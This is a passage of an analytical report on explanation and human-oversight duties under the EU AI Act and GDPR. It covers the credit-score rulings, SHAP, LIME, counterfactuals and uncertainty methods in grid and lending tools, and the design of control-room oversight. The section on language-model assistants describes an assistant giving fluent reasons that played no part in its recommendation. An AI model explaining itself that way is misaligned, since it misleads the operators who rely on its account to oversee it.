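Some researchers and engineers interpret Article 13 more broadly than this. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which translates the Act's requirements into technical checks, interprets the article as covering a system's "decision-making logic" and model explainability. One of its checks is for local interpretability, meaning people can understand the reasons for an individual output. The aai-institute's engineering guide, *Transparency and Provision of Information*, also links explainability techniques to Article 13(1) and to items (b)(iv), (b)(vii) and (d).

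The wording partly supports this reading. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop the system itself to be transparent, while paragraph 2 covers the instructions. If good instructions were always enough, paragraph 1 would add almost nothing. Item (d) also mentions "technical measures put in place to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs", which implies that the system contains such measures.

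The opposing view is that Article 13 requires only good documentation. This follows naturally from the definition of transparency in *Responsible AI in Business*, although that text also describes explainable AI as practically indispensable for companies. The textual case for this view is that paragraph 1 concerns the system's output, not the model, and that the article's title refers to the "provision of information to deployers". The strongest evidence in the text is that items (b)(iv) and (b)(vii) apply only "where applicable". Lawmakers who wanted every high-risk system to explain its outputs would hardly have added those words to the item on explaining outputs.

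That last argument rules out a general requirement for explainable models, but the duty to design for transparency remains, so documentation may not always be enough. An operator can learn from a manual what "92%" means, but not why the tool ranked a particular switching action first. The screen probably has to show a reason, such as which line the action relieves and by how much. The provider can calculate this with an ordinary power-flow simulation, even if a neural network produced the ranking. Knowing what the action would do to the grid is more useful to the operator in the moment than an account of the network's internal weights.

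*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes cards to accompany explanation algorithms, and suggests that they could help providers meet Article 13. It adds that a deployer could use the provider's information to build its own explanation for an affected person. Article 13 does not clearly guarantee that the information will be good enough for that purpose. Article 13(1) refers to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, whereas the right to an explanation is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. A provider might therefore argue that it has complied even if a bank using its system cannot give customers an explanation. Banks would do well to settle in the purchase contract what information the provider must supply.

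### The data-protection right to an explanation

People affected by automated decisions already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

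Scholars long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. As *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts, some saw only a very limited right to be informed, because the GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in Recital 71. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), both about credit scores, have settled much of the dispute.

**SCHUFA (C-634/21).** In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

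The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The ruling relies on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, as a Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary also points out. A score that a loan officer weighs against other evidence might not count as a decision, but a provider cannot escape Article 22 just by calling its output a recommendation.

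In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the CJEU decided in 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing too weak. The company that made the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

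An Austrian court had already found this information inadequate, and a second court had to decide what the company must disclose. The second court's expert recommended giving the woman her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores covering the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the information.

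The CJEU, by contrast, confirmed "a genuine right to an explanation" but held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if the calculation is complex, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the company claims that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

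This suggestion matters for opaque models because a company can rerun almost any scoring model with one missed payment removed and report the new score, even if it cannot follow the model's internal steps. But the Court also requires the company to explain what it actually did, so an example would not be enough if it misrepresented how the system reached its result.

### What Article 86 adds

The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a page with the amended text, applies only when a deployer has made a decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a system under point 2 (critical infrastructure). The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similarly significant degree. The person must also consider that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights, wording that gives weight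 to their own view.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation of the main elements covers the whole decision, including any reasons a human added. Article 86 sets no deadline or format for the explanations.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
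| Who must explain | Whoever controls the data processing, which can be a credit agency | The deployer |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Those based on an AI system's output, even if a person decides |
| Which systems | Any that process personal data | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

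BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard also applies to Article 86. The GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful", and the Court based its standard on the right's purpose of letting people exercise their other rights. BEUC concludes that an explanation must let consumers recognise possible breaches of the Act, including poor data quality or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to an authority. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse one.

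The comparison with the GDPR is a persuasive guide to how clear an explanation should be. BEUC's conclusion about what the explanation should contain goes further than the text of the AI Act, because a report on how the provider validated its data is not obviously a "main element" of one person's loan decision. The Commission could clarify this in guidelines, as BEUC requests.

According to an article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, the right to an explanation is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers only some high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR. Article 86(3) of the AI Act supports this view, since the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

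Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not among the provisions postponed to December 2027 in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke. But Article 111's exemption for older systems also covers deployers, so people probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and some private lenders may never have to comply with it.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses an application for €8,000 of credit after an AI system gives the applicant a score of 540, below the 600 the bank normally expects. If the bank's software refuses automatically, the applicant can request an explanation from the bank under the GDPR. If an outside agency supplied the score and the bank almost always follows it, the applicant can ask the agency for an explanation under the SCHUFA ruling.

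If a loan officer instead reads the score alongside payslips and a letter about a new job, and sometimes approves people with low scores, the decision is probably not solely automated and the GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 can still entitle the applicant to an explanation, because human involvement does not remove that right.

A good answer might be that the officer considered the score along with two other factors, that the score was low mainly because of two missed payments, and that the applicant was still on probation in the new job. The bank could add that the score would have been 610 without the missed payments. This covers both the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the vendor supplies only the number 540, the bank can describe the score's role but can hardly explain why it was low.

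Even here, Article 86 may add little, because it does not apply to the extent that the EU's consumer credit directive already gives the applicant the same right. The directive has its own rules on explanations, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats the GDPR as an important guide to them because the wording is similar.

### A household whose supply is cut

Suppose electricity demand is about to exceed supply on a cold evening. A tool recommends cutting power to 3,000 homes for two hours, and the grid operator agrees. A resident who depends on an electric medical device asks the company why it chose their home.

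The resident cannot rely on Article 86. If the tool is a safety component in critical infrastructure, it falls under point 2 of Annex III, which Article 86 excludes. If the tool serves only to optimise the grid, it may fall under the exclusion that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises, in which case Article 86 does not apply either. The resident cannot rely on Article 13 because it requires the provider to give information to the grid company, not to its customers.

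The GDPR might help in some cases. If the tool selected a district because of the state of the local network, it probably made no automated decision about the resident as an individual. But if it ranked homes by their smart-meter data and the operator approved almost every recommendation, the resident could argue from the SCHUFA ruling that the ranking was itself a decision. A court might not accept this argument, which would extend a ruling about credit scores to a very different setting.

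The same resident has no legal right to reasons for a night without power, but could have one if an electricity supplier refused them a contract because of an AI credit score. Credit scoring has its own entry in Annex III, so Article 86 could apply, and the facts would closely resemble those of *Dun & Bradstreet*.

There is a plausible case for excluding infrastructure from the right to an explanation. Grid decisions usually affect whole areas for technical reasons, explaining them individually to thousands of homes would be costly, and some details could reveal weak points in the network. These reasons are convincing when the operator disconnects a district but much weaker when a tool selects individual homes, because a resident can then reasonably ask why it chose theirs and not the one next door.

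## Explanation methods in sector tools and what they can show

Article 13 leaves the choice of explanation method to the provider. The common methods explain different things, so the right choice depends on who needs the explanation. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the energy sector. Before committing reserves, a control-room operator wants to know why tomorrow's forecast is low. Regulators want assurance that the model behaves sensibly, and engineers want to know whether it has learned a quirk of the data.

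| Method | Question it answers | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | How does the model get from any input to its output? | Auditors and engineers, and operators if the model is small |
| Shapley values | How much did each input move this output away from the average? | Engineers, and operators in a simplified form |
| Local surrogate model | How does the output respond to small changes around this case? | Engineers |
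| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different for another result? | Customers and operators |
| Uncertainty estimate | How far off could this forecast be? | Operators |

### Models that people can read

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a demand model adds 0.4 GW for every degree below 15°C, an auditor can see this from the weight and recompute any forecast by hand. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so a degree can matter more at −5°C than at 12°C. In a small decision tree, the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether tomorrow is a working day, determine the forecast.

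The explanation here is the model itself, so it cannot misdescribe the calculation, but it can still be hard to read. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that additive models with terms for pairs of inputs often learn shapes so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair term to a simple bell-like surface. On six test datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

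### Shapley values: a worked example

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a forecasting model, they divide the difference between a given forecast and the average forecast among the model's inputs. Most engineers calculate Shapley values with the SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) family of methods.

Suppose a model forecasts a country's electricity demand from the temperature and the hour of the day.

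| What the model knows | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 GW |
| Temperature only | 54 GW |
| Hour only | 52 GW |
| Both | 59 GW |

Together the two inputs raise the forecast by 9 GW, but the share of each depends on which one comes first. If the model learns the temperature first, the temperature adds 4 GW and the hour then adds 5. If it learns the hour first, the hour adds 2 GW and the temperature then adds 7. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

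- temperature: (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5 GW
- hour: (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5 GW

These add up to the 9 GW difference. With any number of inputs, the credit for input *j* is the average of f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) over all possible orders of the inputs, where S is the set of inputs that come before *j* and f(S) is the forecast from those inputs alone.

The average does not show the interaction between temperature and the hour. Temperature alone adds 4 GW and the hour alone adds 2 GW. The remaining 3 GW appears only when the model has both inputs, perhaps because people heat their homes most on cold evenings. The method splits those 3 GW equally, so an operator who sees "temperature: +5.5 GW" cannot tell that 1.5 GW of it depends on the hour.

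The numbers also do not show that cold weather caused the extra demand. The model might be using temperature as a stand-in for short winter days, when people switch on their lights earlier. Khan and colleagues similarly warn that a large SHAP value in a solar plant model shows only that the model relies on an input, so a claim about the plant itself needs separate physical evidence.

The credits also don't show whether the forecast is right. If actual demand turns out to be 53 GW, they are still 5.5 and 3.5, because they divide up only the forecast. If a broken thermometer reads −10°C on a mild day, the method will credit the false reading. That could still help an alert operator, who may wonder why temperature matters so much that day.

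Calculating these values can be slow. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other days and reruns the model many times. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) calculates that explaining one forecast from a week-ahead load model with 2,184 input values takes about 4.4 million runs with a widely used algorithm. This took eight minutes, which is too slow for an operator who has three minutes to act. The filled-in values can also be absurd, such as 30°C in winter. The team therefore grouped the inputs and trained a model to cope with missing ones, which cut the time to 0.6 seconds.

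### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one around a single case. The best-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the case and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. For the 59 GW forecast, the simple model might show that each further degree of cold adds 0.8 GW. An engineer can use this to check whether the complex model responds sensibly, although the result depends on how the software generates the altered copies and may change from one run to the next.

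A LIME slope and a Shapley value measure different things. If every heater is already running at full power below −10°C, further cold adds nothing to demand. At −12°C, temperature could then have a LIME slope of almost zero but a large Shapley value, because demand is far above average.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the result. The bank's answer to the refused loan applicant included a counterfactual about the two missed payments. A grid operator might read that an overload warning would clear if a nearby wind farm produced 60 MW less.

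*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes that methods define the "smallest" change differently, so one case can have several valid counterfactuals. A bank could tell an applicant about the missed payments, or say that another €300 of monthly income would have been enough. Both explanations might be true, and the bank could choose whichever is less likely to prompt a complaint.

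### Uncertainty estimates

An operator may care less about why a forecast is 59 GW than about how wrong it could be. A prediction interval gives a range, for example 56 to 62 GW with 80% probability. Unlike most explanations, such intervals are easy to check, because about 80% of actual values over a year should fall inside them.

Khan and colleagues ran this check on day-ahead forecasts for a small solar plant in Porto. Their 80% intervals contained only 64.5% of the actual values, so an operator who trusted the 80% label would have underestimated the uncertainty. The team then used the misses in six months of data held back from training to widen every interval by 0.32 kW on each side. This correction is small for a plant with a capacity of about 16 kW, but it raised coverage to 81.7%. The technique, called conformal calibration, assumes that the future resembles the held-back months, which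 is only roughly true of weather.

Coverage can also be good over a whole year but poor on some days. The most accurate tree-based model in the Porto test had a typical error of 10.3% of capacity in clear hours but 14.6% in overcast ones, mostly because the weather forecast had missed the clouds. A provider should therefore report coverage separately for the conditions that worry operators most.

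### Three studies of energy forecasts

*AI Explainability and Governance in Smart Energy Systems*, a review by Alsaigh, Mehmood and Katib (2022), found that research on explainable AI in energy was fragmented and covered only a few problems, including forecasting and grid stability. Three later studies of forecasting examine the explanations in more detail.

The Porto study used three years of hourly solar output and regional weather forecasts, and reserved the final year for testing. Khan and colleagues explained one of the better models with SHAP. Forecast sunlight was the most important input, moving the model's prediction by 2.1 kW on average, compared with 0.55 kW for the next input. When they retrained the model on five different periods, the top three inputs stayed the same.

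Hertel and colleagues used hourly load data from the German grid operator TransnetBW to forecast load for the following week. Their model was almost as accurate as an ordinary Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a typical error of 266 MW against 263 MW. According to the explanations, past load was the most important input to their model, while the hour and the day of the week were most important to the ordinary Transformer. They take this as a sign that the two models learned different patterns, but they explained the models with different SHAP algorithms, which could account for part of the difference. On artificial data, where they knew how much each input contributed to the result, their own explanation method came closer to the correct values than the alternatives did.

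*Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same grid, tested two general-purpose forecasting models that had not been trained on the operator's data. Their day-ahead forecasts were competitive with those of a Transformer trained on several years of that data. According to SHAP, both models used weather and holidays in ways that matched expert knowledge. This agreement is useful but weak evidence, because a misleading explanation can also look plausible to an expert.

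None of the three studies tested its explanations on grid operators. The closest example, from mining, is *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026), which gathered informal feedback from three experts on explanations of recommended settings for an ore-crushing machine. The experts found the explanations helpful but skipped the detailed breakdown of credits to look for the recommendation. They also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". The team moved a one-sentence summary to the top and removed the raw SHAP values. A formal user study is still to come.

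*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving congestion. An experiment with the tool could show some operators only the plans and others the plans with the reasons for them, then compare their choices.

### Whether explanations are faithful

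An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Correlated inputs make faithfulness hard to judge. For example, forecast sunlight, the sun's height and the sunlight expected under a clear sky rise and fall together, so a model can get much the same information from any of them.

Khan and colleagues removed four overlapping sunlight inputs from their model and retrained it. The error barely changed, from 11.79% to 11.85% of capacity. But the average credit for the sun's height rose from 0.12 to 0.76 kW, which made it the second most important input even though the plant had not changed. The original ranking had also been stable across retraining, so a stable ranking does not prove that an input matters physically.

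Two models can also reach the same predictions for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, their SHAP rankings differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5), most often when one model was linear and the other was made of decision trees. Each explanation may be right about its own model, so the difference is not necessarily a fault in SHAP. It matters when a bank gives a customer one of these explanations as the reason for a refusal, because an equally accurate model might have produced a different one.

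Explanation methods can disagree about the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. One recalled a loan denial where one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against. The researchers then surveyed 24 data scientists about how they resolved disagreements. In 86% of the answers, respondents either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

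Some of these conflicts are only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many methods compute different quantities and so need not agree. It advises engineers to check that the methods being compared explain the same output, use the same baseline, treat missing inputs alike and draw enough samples. This advice is sound, but a customer who receives two conflicting reasons cannot make these checks.

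Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a more direct test. They try to rebuild a model's predictions from an explanation, which should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its inputs. They tested this on 13 real and 9 artificial datasets. SHAP did best on real data with correlated inputs, but simple curves of each input's average effect did slightly better when the inputs were independent. They also damaged some explanations on purpose, and several established quality scores rated the damaged versions higher than the originals. Such a score in a provider's documentation is therefore weak evidence that the tool's explanations describe the model accurately.

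### Whether explanations improve decisions

A faithful explanation may still not help anyone decide. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases involving fraud, credit and similar risks. In each review, the participant saw the model's score, usually with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation, and decided whether the case was risky.

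None of the eight kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy. Several made participants more confident, and the one with the strongest effect raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by more than half. Standard measures of explanation quality did not predict which explanations people found clear. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. The study also tested only Shapley explanations, and fraud analysts work under different conditions from grid operators. Still, more confidence without more accuracy is a problem in a control room, where the operator is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes.

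Readable models can have this problem too. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, cited by Krishna and colleagues, supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors. One plausible reason is that people who can follow each step pay less attention to whether the result makes sense.

Explanations can still be useful despite these findings. An engineer can use SHAP to choose inputs, as *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region* (2025) does for demand peaks in Texas, and then measure whether the forecasts improve. Explanations shown to operators need a comparable test, in which operators make decisions with and without them, including in cases where the tool is wrong.

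### The dispute over opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes work should use readable models from the start. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace the model. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Readable models also make it easier to add outside knowledge. For example, a judge who can see that a risk score ignores the seriousness of the current crime knows to consider it separately.

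Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data with meaningful inputs. One example is a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by 1% at most. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions. In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones with carefully built inputs.

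The Porto results support this view. Linear regression had an error of 12.3% of capacity, compared with 11.6% for the best neural network. The choice of inputs mattered more, and with the full set, the linear model beat every tree-based model that Khan and colleagues trained on weather data alone. The best of those had an error of 14.4%.

The counterargument is that some tasks need complex models to be accurate enough. In the week-ahead forecasts by Hertel and colleagues, linear regression had a typical error of 554 MW, about twice that of the Transformer. The difference is about 2% of the region's usual peak load of around 14 GW, and a grid operator might have to cover it with expensive reserves. For French regional load, *GraphToolbox* (2026) reports errors of about 1,200 MW for additive models and about 900 MW for neural networks that link neighbouring regions.

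Neither comparison settles whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. Hertel and colleagues did not test an additive model, which would probably have done better than a linear one. The French networks used different inputs from the additive models, which may explain part of their advantage. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises one study that found readable models were somewhat less accurate, to a limited extent, in 16 pharmaceutical tasks, and another that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy in public policy. According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), systematic tests of readable models are still scarce.

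Rudin is right that a provider should start with a readable model. The provider should build the best one it can, with well-chosen inputs, and then test on its own data how much accuracy an opaque model adds. A gain of half a percentage point rarely justifies a model that nobody can inspect. Halving the error of a load forecast may well justify one, because operators can compare each forecast with actual demand within days. The case for an opaque model is weaker in credit scoring, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

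### When the tool is a language-model assistant

Shapley values have faults, but they are at least computed by running the model. When an operator asks a language-model assistant why it recommends opening a switch, the assistant generates new text, and the reasons in it may have played no part in the recommendation. It might cite a heavily loaded line when it had in fact copied a similar case from its training data, and this explanation would read as fluently as an accurate one.

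One solution is to keep the language model out of the calculation. In the ore-crushing system by Darm and colleagues, an optimiser chooses the settings, a Shapley method computes how much each factor contributed, and the language model only puts the results into words. In one example, the system lowered the pressure by 3 bar. The request for a coarser product accounted for a drop of about 3.5 bar, and coarser ore accounted for a rise of 0.5 bar. The language model could still misstate these figures, but a simple program could check its text against them.

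Another solution is to justify the recommendation instead of explaining how the assistant reached it. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes an AI agent that decides which customers to reconnect first after an outage. On a small test network, a separate calculation confirmed that its plan was feasible, overloaded no lines, restored a critical customer and scored higher than the other candidate plans. But the calculation compares only the candidates it is given, so it cannot identify a better plan outside that set.

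The French grid operator RTE is taking a similar approach for longer studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an assistant that turns an engineer's request into steps, runs them in an established grid simulator and summarises the results. It can export the study as a script that an engineer can use to rerun the calculations. In early tests, it completed an analysis of what happens when a single grid element fails, including on networks as large as RTE's own.

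The simulator's results are often too long for the language model to process, so the software filters and condenses them first. Engineers can still request the full results, and may need to, because an accurate summary can leave out the one line they are worried about. RTE has not yet run its planned user studies. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) tests an assistant's answers to operators' questions on standard test networks. It likewise describes its evaluation as a check of faithfulness, not a user study.

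A log of the assistant's calculations shows which ones it ran and their results, but not why it chose them. An engineer reviewing the study therefore still has to check whether an important calculation is missing.

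## What human oversight requires of the tool and its users

An explanation is of little use to an operator who lacks the time to read it or the authority to reject the advice. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign people to that task. The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of either article.

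### What Article 14 asks of the provider

According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text, human oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular" where those risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements good data and testing, and a provider cannot rely on a watchful operator to make up for a weak model. Oversight also has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

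Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider builds some of them into the system, where technically feasible, and may leave others to the deployer. For the control-room tool, the provider might build in a warning about unfamiliar grid conditions and leave the grid operator to put a second person on shift during storms. The provider must identify both kinds before the system goes on the market.

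The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

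For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, for example in policing. For all other high-risk systems, Article 14 sets no number of overseers and no minimum time for a decision.

The Act also doesn't define "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set clear standards for when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. A European standard on oversight is still in development.

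### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A control-room operator who has to phone a manager before rejecting a recommendation probably lacks the necessary authority, and one who also watches three other systems may lack the necessary support.

Deployers also have to:

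- use the system in accordance with its instructions
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control those data
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the provider and the authority if it may present a risk even when used as instructed
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider
- keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months
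- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace.

Six months is a short time to keep a grid tool's logs. If a warning fails in a January ice storm, the grid operator could delete the log in July, before anyone can see whether the fault returns the next winter. The intended purpose of such a tool probably requires keeping logs for several winters.

The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. This could cause disputes if, for example, the instructions call for two trained operators per shift and a utility schedules only one. The utility could cite this freedom, but it must still follow the instructions and provide the necessary support. A provider that considers the second operator essential should explain in the instructions which risk that person controls.

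Grid operators have to document less than banks do. Before using an AI system to assess creditworthiness, a bank must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, including how it will implement human oversight. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 27 exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. A grid operator would still benefit from writing a similar oversight plan, because without one it may be unable to show who was assigned to oversee the tool during an incident.

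The two articles cover much of what researchers think an overseer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change outcomes, access to relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions, which include staying willing to do the job attentively. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. A provider can do little about attention and motivation, which depend more on shifts, workload and management.

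### Approval, supervision and authority

People can oversee a system by approving each output, by supervising it with the power to intervene, or by deciding whether it runs and within what limits. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), calls these human participation, control and command. The first two are better known as human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes approval from supervision by what happens if the person does nothing. If the operator is out of the room, a switching action that needs approval does not happen, but one that the operator can only veto goes ahead. The screens for approval and veto may look almost identical, with the same recommendation and two buttons.

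They also argue that approving outputs is not in itself oversight. A person who must approve every decision, and does so without thinking, is just another step in the process. An overseer must be prepared and able to monitor the process from outside and intervene in it. This fits the word "effectively" in Article 14, but the article does not separate the two roles so strictly. It expressly covers systems that make recommendations for human decisions, and a person who declines a bad recommendation is using one of the five abilities.

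Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, and that sometimes nobody else is available. They warn that such a person knows the process well but may lose the critical distance that oversight requires. One remedy is to have someone outside the control room also review patterns across many decisions. For example, if operators accepted all 400 recommendations last month, the reviewer can check whether the tool was right every time, which no operator could do during a shift.

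### Matching oversight to the time available

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches forms of oversight to tasks in critical infrastructure. The table applies a similar approach to grid tools.

| Time to act | Task | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Grid protection and automatic balancing | People set limits in advance, review events afterwards and can take the function out of service |
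| Minutes | Relieving an overloaded line | An operator approves each switching action |
| Hours | Planning for tomorrow's congestion | An operator compares several plans and approves one |
| Days or weeks | Maintenance planning | Engineers supervise the tool's rankings and approve each outage |

People are too slow to help in the fastest tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation of these tasks if design and safeguards ensure safety, and note that the AI Act does not prohibit it. AESIA holds that a human must be present at some point in the process, and that checks and governance must be stricter when people have less control. Many protection relays follow fixed rules and probably aren't AI systems, so Article 14 would apply to them only if a provider added a learned component.

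*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing events afterwards is not enough by itself when an action's irreversible results would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a grid operator cannot undo an injury caused by an outage, even though it can reconnect the line within minutes.

The consequences of an error and the operator's mental load matter as well as time. Sharma and Pursiainen assign predictive maintenance to supervision, because the system is stable and a person can override it. That makes sense for a tool that continually ranks transformers by wear. But taking a transformer out of service for a week weakens the grid, and engineers have days to decide, so there is no good reason to let the tool schedule the outage by default.

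### Features that support each ability

Even with an interface designed for oversight, operators can oversee the tool only if their organisation makes it possible. For the control-room tool, a provider and a grid operator could divide the work as follows.

| Ability | On the screen | In the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and spot anomalies | A warning when conditions fall outside the range of the training data | Training on known failures; regular comparison of forecasts with actual flows |
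| Stay aware of automation bias | Evidence against a recommendation as well as for it | Simulator exercises that include wrong recommendations |
| Interpret output | Units, times and a confidence range; alternatives side by side | A test after training, with real screens |
| Decline or override | A reject button as easy to reach as the accept button; a short recorded reason | Authority to reject advice without asking a manager |
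| Stop the tool | A clear off switch and a display of any unfinished actions | Practised manual operation, with enough staff to carry it out |

**Confidence and unfamiliar conditions.** A confidence range helps only if someone has checked it against actual results, since it may be too narrow, as the first ranges for the Porto solar plant were. Even a well-checked range can mislead when the grid is in a state that the training data don't cover. For example, if two lines are out for repair at once and the data contain no such day, the model may still produce a narrow range. The operator therefore needs a separate warning when conditions differ from those tested.

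Sharma and Pursiainen point out that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators and delay their responses. A provider should therefore test how often the warning appears in a normal week, as well as whether it appears when it should.

To counter automation bias, AESIA recommends a forced-error mode, in which the tool deliberately gives wrong recommendations to test users' judgement and how far they trust the system. A false recommendation in a live control room could cause an accident, so a grid operator should run this mode in a simulator. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Whether this awareness helps them catch errors is an empirical question.

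If five operators reject recommendations because of the same faulty sensor, the provider can use their recorded reasons to find the fault. But if a form appears only after a rejection, accepting becomes the quicker choice on a busy shift. It is better to offer a few one-tap reasons, such as "crew on site" or "wrong measurement", and collect details later. The reviewer can also ask operators to explain a sample of their acceptances.

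A tool that carries out a sequence of actions is harder to stop safely than one that only gives advice, which is easy to switch off. Suppose a plan opens one switch, closes a second and opens a third. If the operator stops it after the second step, the grid may be in a worse state than at the start or the end. To stop safely, the tool then has to finish the sequence or reverse it, and the operator has to be able to see which is happening.

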